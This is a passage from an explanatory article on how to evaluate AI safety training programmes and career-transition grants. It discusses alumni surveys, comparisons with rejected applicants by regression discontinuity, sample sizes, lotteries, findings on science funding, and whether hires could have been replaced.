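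Open Philanthropy nevertheless stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates at the end of 2024. The same organisers reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Paying undergraduates for such work was also unusual in other fields. Rose thought organisers who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't have to defend their pay as well, but called the decision difficult. Graduate students kept their stipends because paying them is more normal and their time is usually worth more.

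Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, objected that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. Another commenter replied that a paid organiser may do more than a volunteer, but not enough more to justify the pay, and that paying a group's leaders makes it less appealing to altruistic students. A third wanted an exception for students in financial need, who are the most likely to be unable to organise without the money.

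The survey's question is fairly easy to answer, since a student probably has some idea of how many hours she would volunteer. Knowing what career she would have had is much harder. But the funder was paying or had paid every student who answered, and more hours of organising don't necessarily lead anyone into AI safety.

### Evidence from training programmes

Training programmes have published more about their alumni than funders have about individual recipients, but an audit of 17 programmes found none with a comparison group. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI safety, and another 29% were doing independent research on it. The share of all alumni doing either kind of work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what those who didn't reply were doing. Independent research isn't always a settled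 career. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

MATS also asked alumni whether they would have published their research without the programme, and 78% said publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. That figure combines people who see a small chance that MATS was essential with people who are nearly sure it was. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

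The finding most relevant to career-transition grants is that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The stipend didn't determine whether that 30% took part, though the programme could still have changed their careers. The other 70% wanted some payment but might have accepted less. Alumni who remember MATS as the start of their careers may also overestimate what they would have given up to attend.

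MATS provides much more than money. In the same survey, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of their peers. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, the 123 respondents most often mentioned better skills, a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference as benefits. MATS treats that survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond. Someone who spends six months studying at home on a grant can also gain skills but is less likely to gain the rest, so MATS's results are a poor guide to what a grant alone achieves.

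The programmes also share alumni. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, would not exist without the programme. Apollo's founder Marius Hobbhahn had started safety research on an LTFF grant in 2022, before joining MATS. AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams for a few weeks, lists two Apollo founders among its alumni. MATS, the LTFF and AI Safety Camp could each count Apollo as a success, just as Souly could be counted as a success for the course, the grant and the internship.

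AI Safety Camp also commissioned an outside assessment, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024). Only 24 people, about 10% of all participants, replied to the survey, so Holton and Yagudin also looked up the careers of 101 people from three past camps. They then estimated in several ways how many participants had become safety researchers because of the camp.

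| How they counted | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI or AI safety publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin preferred the second method and settled on 5–10%. Looking people up avoids the problem of who chooses to reply, but assessors must still judge whether the camp changed someone's path. The second method could count a beginner with no research experience who was heading for AI safety anyway, and it leaves out experienced machine-learning researchers whom the camp may have redirected. The assessors acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in the field. They also disclosed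 that both directors of their firm, Arb Research, were alumni of the camp, though Holton, who led the investigation, had no such connection.

Holton and Yagudin then compared the camp with upskilling grants. At a rate of 5–10%, they estimated that the camp cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. LTFF's upskilling grants paid an average of $53,000 a year, so they concluded that the camp did at least as well, even if every grant produced a researcher who would otherwise not have entered the field. But many upskilling grants last only some months. A six-month grant at that rate costs $26,500. If every such grant produced an additional researcher, the cost per researcher would fall within the camp's range, but if only one in ten did, it would be $265,000. LTFF has not published the information needed to tell which success rate is closer to the truth.

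## Comparing recipients with applicants who were turned down

Funders and training programmes already have records of the applicants they turned down. If those applicants went on to work in AI safety nearly as often as recipients did, the funding or training probably changed little.

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's courses, to see whether any had compared the people they accepted with the applicants they turned down. She used AI to search their published results, then checked every figure herself. None had published results for any comparison group, although she says they all score applicants and reject most of them. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs, a research programme, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety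 or security, but it gives this figure only in recruitment posts.

The audit covered training programmes, not CDTF or LTFF. Those two funders don't seem to have published a comparison with rejected applicants either, but the method Thomas-Walters proposes could in principle work for their grants too.

### Looking up people on both sides of the line

Suppose a programme scored its applicants out of 100 and accepted everyone above 70. An evaluator would use the old scores to list the people who got between 65 and 75, then search public sources, such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings, to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. She would then compare the accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed out. This method doesn't need a survey, so it avoids the bias that can arise when only some people reply.

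Even in that narrow band, an applicant with 74 is probably a little stronger than one with 66. Regression discontinuity allows for this by estimating how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the cutoff, then measuring the gap between the two trends at the cutoff. If the share of applicants working in the field rises steadily from 45% at a score of 65 to 50% just below the cutoff of 70, but is 60% just above it, the estimated effect is ten percentage points.

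This method assumes that applicants just above and just below the line are much alike, which is more plausible if scores are noisy. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes a small test in which an anonymous senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior people on a ten-point scale, then guessed in hindsight how they had rated each person at a first meeting. The later ratings were only 0.05 higher on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is a lot when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. A single meeting isn't a scored application, but it would still be surprising if assessors could reliably tell a 69 from a 71.

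Applicants gave their details to get a place or a grant, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to ask past applicants for consent or document a legitimate interest in using their data. Thomas-Walters also wants programmes to hide names during the analysis and not report on individuals. Rejected applicants have less reason to consent, so asking for consent could leave them underrepresented in the comparison. A consent checkbox on future application forms would avoid most of this problem.

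One commenter worried that a programme could run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. She also recommends that the person deciding who counts as working on AI safety not know who was accepted. That may be hard to arrange, because people list fellowships and grants on their profiles.

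Measuring outcomes after 18 months suits a short course better than some career grants. A CDTF recipient who starts a PhD will still be a student then, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether a PhD on AI safety counts. Measuring only once can also miss that a grant helped people enter the field sooner. In the earlier invented example, a grant raises the share working in the field by 30 percentage points after six months but by only ten after 18 months, because some applicants would have moved a year later without it. It would be better to record when each person started their first job in the field.

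### How many people it would take

Suppose half of the near misses end up working in AI safety. To detect a given improvement among recipients, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares working in the field without and with the grant. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test a 5% chance of finding an effect if the grant has none, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% requires 167 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires 385.

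Those numbers apply only if the two groups differ only by chance. Regression discontinuity needs more people, because it has to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of a higher score. In an example on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, it needs four times as many people as a randomised trial under favourable assumptions. Evaluators usually also discard applicants whose scores are far from the line, and Deke and Dragoset found in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that the realistic multiple in four education studies was between 9 and 17.

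| Share working in the field | Randomised, per group | Four times as many | 9 to 17 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 65% | 167 | about 670 | about 1,500 to 2,800 |
| 50% → 60% | 385 | about 1,540 | about 3,500 to 6,500 |

There are far too few career grants for that. BlueDot has made 84 career-transition grants. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a number for CDTF, but if its grants are about as large as BlueDot's, it has made roughly 150 to 220, not all for AI safety. LTFF made more than 820 grants of all kinds. Most recipients won't have scored close to the line. If one in five did, finding 167 of them would take 835 career grants.

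A full regression discontinuity on one funder's grants is therefore not feasible. Thomas-Walters expects the same of most training programmes, whose cohorts range from about a dozen people to 60 or more, and suggests either pooling several programmes or simply comparing accepted applicants with those who were narrowly rejected. Pooling makes it harder to tell which programme works. The simple comparison is feasible but crude. With 40 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to nearly 80% in the share of people with a given outcome, so finding no difference would not rule out a worthwhile effect.

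*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* is an example of what a study of this size can produce. It compares recipients of a training award for clinical researchers with rejected applicants, not only near misses. Of 65 recipients, 72% later won funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compared with 58% of 180 rejected applicants, a difference that was barely statistically significant at the 5% level. For one important class of NIH grants, the figures were 45% and 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also left out people who had stopped doing this kind of research, so it couldn't show whether the award kept anyone in the field.

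### Rolling applications and lotteries

A training programme with 30 places can rank its applicants and accept the top 30. LTFF took applications all year, and its standard for funding could change with the money available. It also had to choose between very different plans, such as a few months of self-study and a year of research. Scores given at different times of year may therefore not be comparable.

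Regression discontinuity can work without a quota, because it needs only a rule that connects scores to decisions. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, said that a programme may accept everyone above a fixed bar, whether that is 15 people or 25, but that the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates are still much alike. A grantmaker could record each application's score and the bar at the time, then compare applications by their distance from the bar, analysing those for PhDs separately from those for short periods of study.

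A funder that often overrides the scores poses a more serious problem. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) faced this in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which studied an NIH fellowship. Some NIH institutes had passed over well-scored applications in favour of ones that better fitted their priorities, so the researchers matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Matching can't account for anything that influenced the decision but wasn't recorded, such as a good impression in an interview.

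Career funders also override scores because they screen for need. If the evaluator counts applicants as near misses when CDTF rejected them for already having equivalent funding, the grants will look less useful than they are. To exclude these applicants, the evaluator would need records of why the funder rejected each one.

A lottery would remove most of these difficulties. The funder would accept its clear favourites, reject the clearly unsuitable and draw lots among the close candidates. Winners and losers would then differ only by chance, so the smaller sample sizes would apply and nobody would have to model the scores. A lottery wouldn't require extra rejections if the funder had money for only half of the close candidates, but if it had money for all of them, it would have to turn away people it wants to fund.

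Some commenters thought it unfair that an applicant could be among the best and lose by chance. Another replied that ranking close candidates is mostly noise, so a funder that announces the lottery beforehand is more honest about how it chooses. The funder could also give losers a certificate saying that they had qualified for the draw.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected for other reasons. Mentors at MATS are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best of them won't work with people they didn't pick. He also thinks that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear. This is a reasonable case against a lottery at MATS, but individual grants seldom depend on a volunteer mentor. His objections also don't apply to looking up past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because that changes nothing for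 current fellows and enough time has already passed for older cohorts' results to appear.

### What happened to scientists near the line

Near-miss comparisons are common in science funding, where agencies have more applicants and better records than AI safety funders. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the lowest-ranked winners and highest-ranked losers of a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhDs, which the funder awards strictly in order of score. Later, 26% of these winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of these losers. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers had become full professors. But the grant did not detectably increase publications or citations.

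Much of the gap in later funding arose because rejected applicants stopped applying. Only 40% of them entered the mid-career competition, compared with 59% of winners. Bol and colleagues found that this difference wasn't because rejected applicants had left academia or the country. Something similar may happen in AI safety, since LawrenceC has met people who gave up on the field after MATS turned them down.

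Comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out measures any harm done by rejection as well as the good done by the grant. If rejection drives one in ten of those applicants out of the field, recipients will appear ten percentage points more likely to stay, even if the grant achieves nothing. A funder deciding whether to accept one more applicant should count that harm, because rejecting the applicant would cause it. But avoiding that harm isn't a benefit of running the programme, since nobody would be rejected if the programme didn't exist.

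The Dutch result may also be unusually large. A later replication covered 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won a first grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the raw gap was therefore a selection effect, which a funder could mistake for an effect of its grants if it compared recipients with everyone it rejected.

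NIH postdoctoral awards are closer to career-transition grants in size and purpose. Jacob and Lefgren's *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011) used regression discontinuity on applications from 1980 to 2000. It found that an award led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. Heggeness and colleagues estimate that, for applicants between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. A fellowship cost about $49,000 in 2008, close to what BlueDot now pays for a career transition.

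These applicants already had doctorates, sponsors and a place in biomedical research. Many who were turned down could take another postdoctoral post, so the studies mostly compare two ways of continuing as a scientist. A software engineer whom BlueDot rejects may stay in software, so a grant could have a larger effect on her. But if the effect were only seven percentage points, even a study that awarded grants by lottery would need about 790 people in each group to detect it, assuming half would enter the field without a grant.

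*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won a much larger grant from the NIH, worth about $1.3 million over five years, with those who narrowly missed one. A near miss brought a 12.6% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system. But those who stayed went on to write better-cited papers than the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

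This could be because the weaker near misses dropped out, raising the average of those who remained. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share, and the gap persisted. They suggest that the setback itself made people better. The replication across 14 programmes casts doubt on that. It found a similar pattern among people who reapplied, but no clear difference when it compared everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they reapplied. The replication paper suggests that unsuccessful applicants may be especially likely to reapply if their work is already well cited.

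These scientists were already applying to run their own projects, so little of this applies to someone using $50,000 to learn machine learning. But the methodological problem is the same. An evaluator who looked only at rejected applicants still active in AI safety would find an impressive group and might conclude that rejection had done them no harm.

### The best applicants

Several commenters objected that comparing applicants near the admission cutoff leaves out the people who matter most. The ML4Good commenter said that in a group of 15, the best three often achieve more than the other 12 together, and that people who barely got in are rarely among the best. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may change their careers least. She accepted that her method can help decide whether a programme should take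 70 people instead of 60, but not whether it should exist.

Both arguments are plausible, and neither side had data on what the strongest applicants would have done without help. The senior researcher's ratings suggest that assessors can miss exceptional people. Of the 60 people rated, the two who later looked most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some people who go on to do exceptional work may therefore be close to the funding cutoff. But if only two people in 60 do such work, a study of 40 recipients and 40 near misses would include too few of them for us to learn anything.

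Kidd defended MATS by saying that it exists mainly to get strong people into safety work sooner, not to reach people who would otherwise never have entered the field. By that standard, the programme could succeed even if every near miss eventually got a job in AI safety. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes the comparison easier, because the time it takes someone to find a first job is easy to observe. Evaluators can therefore check a funder's claim of acceleration by measuring how many months sooner recipients find that job than near misses do.

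Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS internally in detail, and might know more about AI safety than an outside evaluator would. He would still prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, but thinks few people have the expertise. Private analyses may well improve the funder's decisions, but nobody else can check how it estimated what fellows would have done otherwise. Before the audit came out, Coefficient Giving had reviewed grants to organisations that help people change careers. It said that applicant organisations monitored their outcomes in very different ways and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

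### Asking employers

Applicant records can't show who else would have taken a recipient's job, so comparing recipients with near misses can overstate how many people a grant adds to the field. Suppose two equally good applicants want the same post, one gets a grant, and the employer hires that one because of it. The evaluator finds the recipient in the field and the near miss outside it, which looks like a large effect, even though one of the two would have had the job without the grant.

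How often this happens depends on what employers are short of. For MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described many talented juniors competing for places at organisations with too few senior people to supervise them. If they are right, a grant that turns a software engineer into one more junior candidate may add little, while one that helps an experienced researcher switch fields could add a good deal, partly because that researcher could supervise others. The report relies on interviewees' impressions and does not count vacancies.

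Another objection to the audit is that programmes help employers by finding good candidates for them. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real benefit even if every alumnus would have found a job anyway, and suggested asking hiring managers what the search would otherwise have cost. In the same interviews, employers told MATS Research that they rely heavily on having worked with someone or on a trusted colleague's reference, and that fellowships let them watch candidates for months. This benefit therefore probably comes mostly from training programmes rather than upskilling grants.

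Thomas-Walters would test whether a particular hire was replaceable by asking the hiring manager at the time who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if the chosen candidate hadn't applied. She found only one organisation that had come close to asking this, 80,000 Hours, which reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. How long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would show whether the field is short of people more generally.
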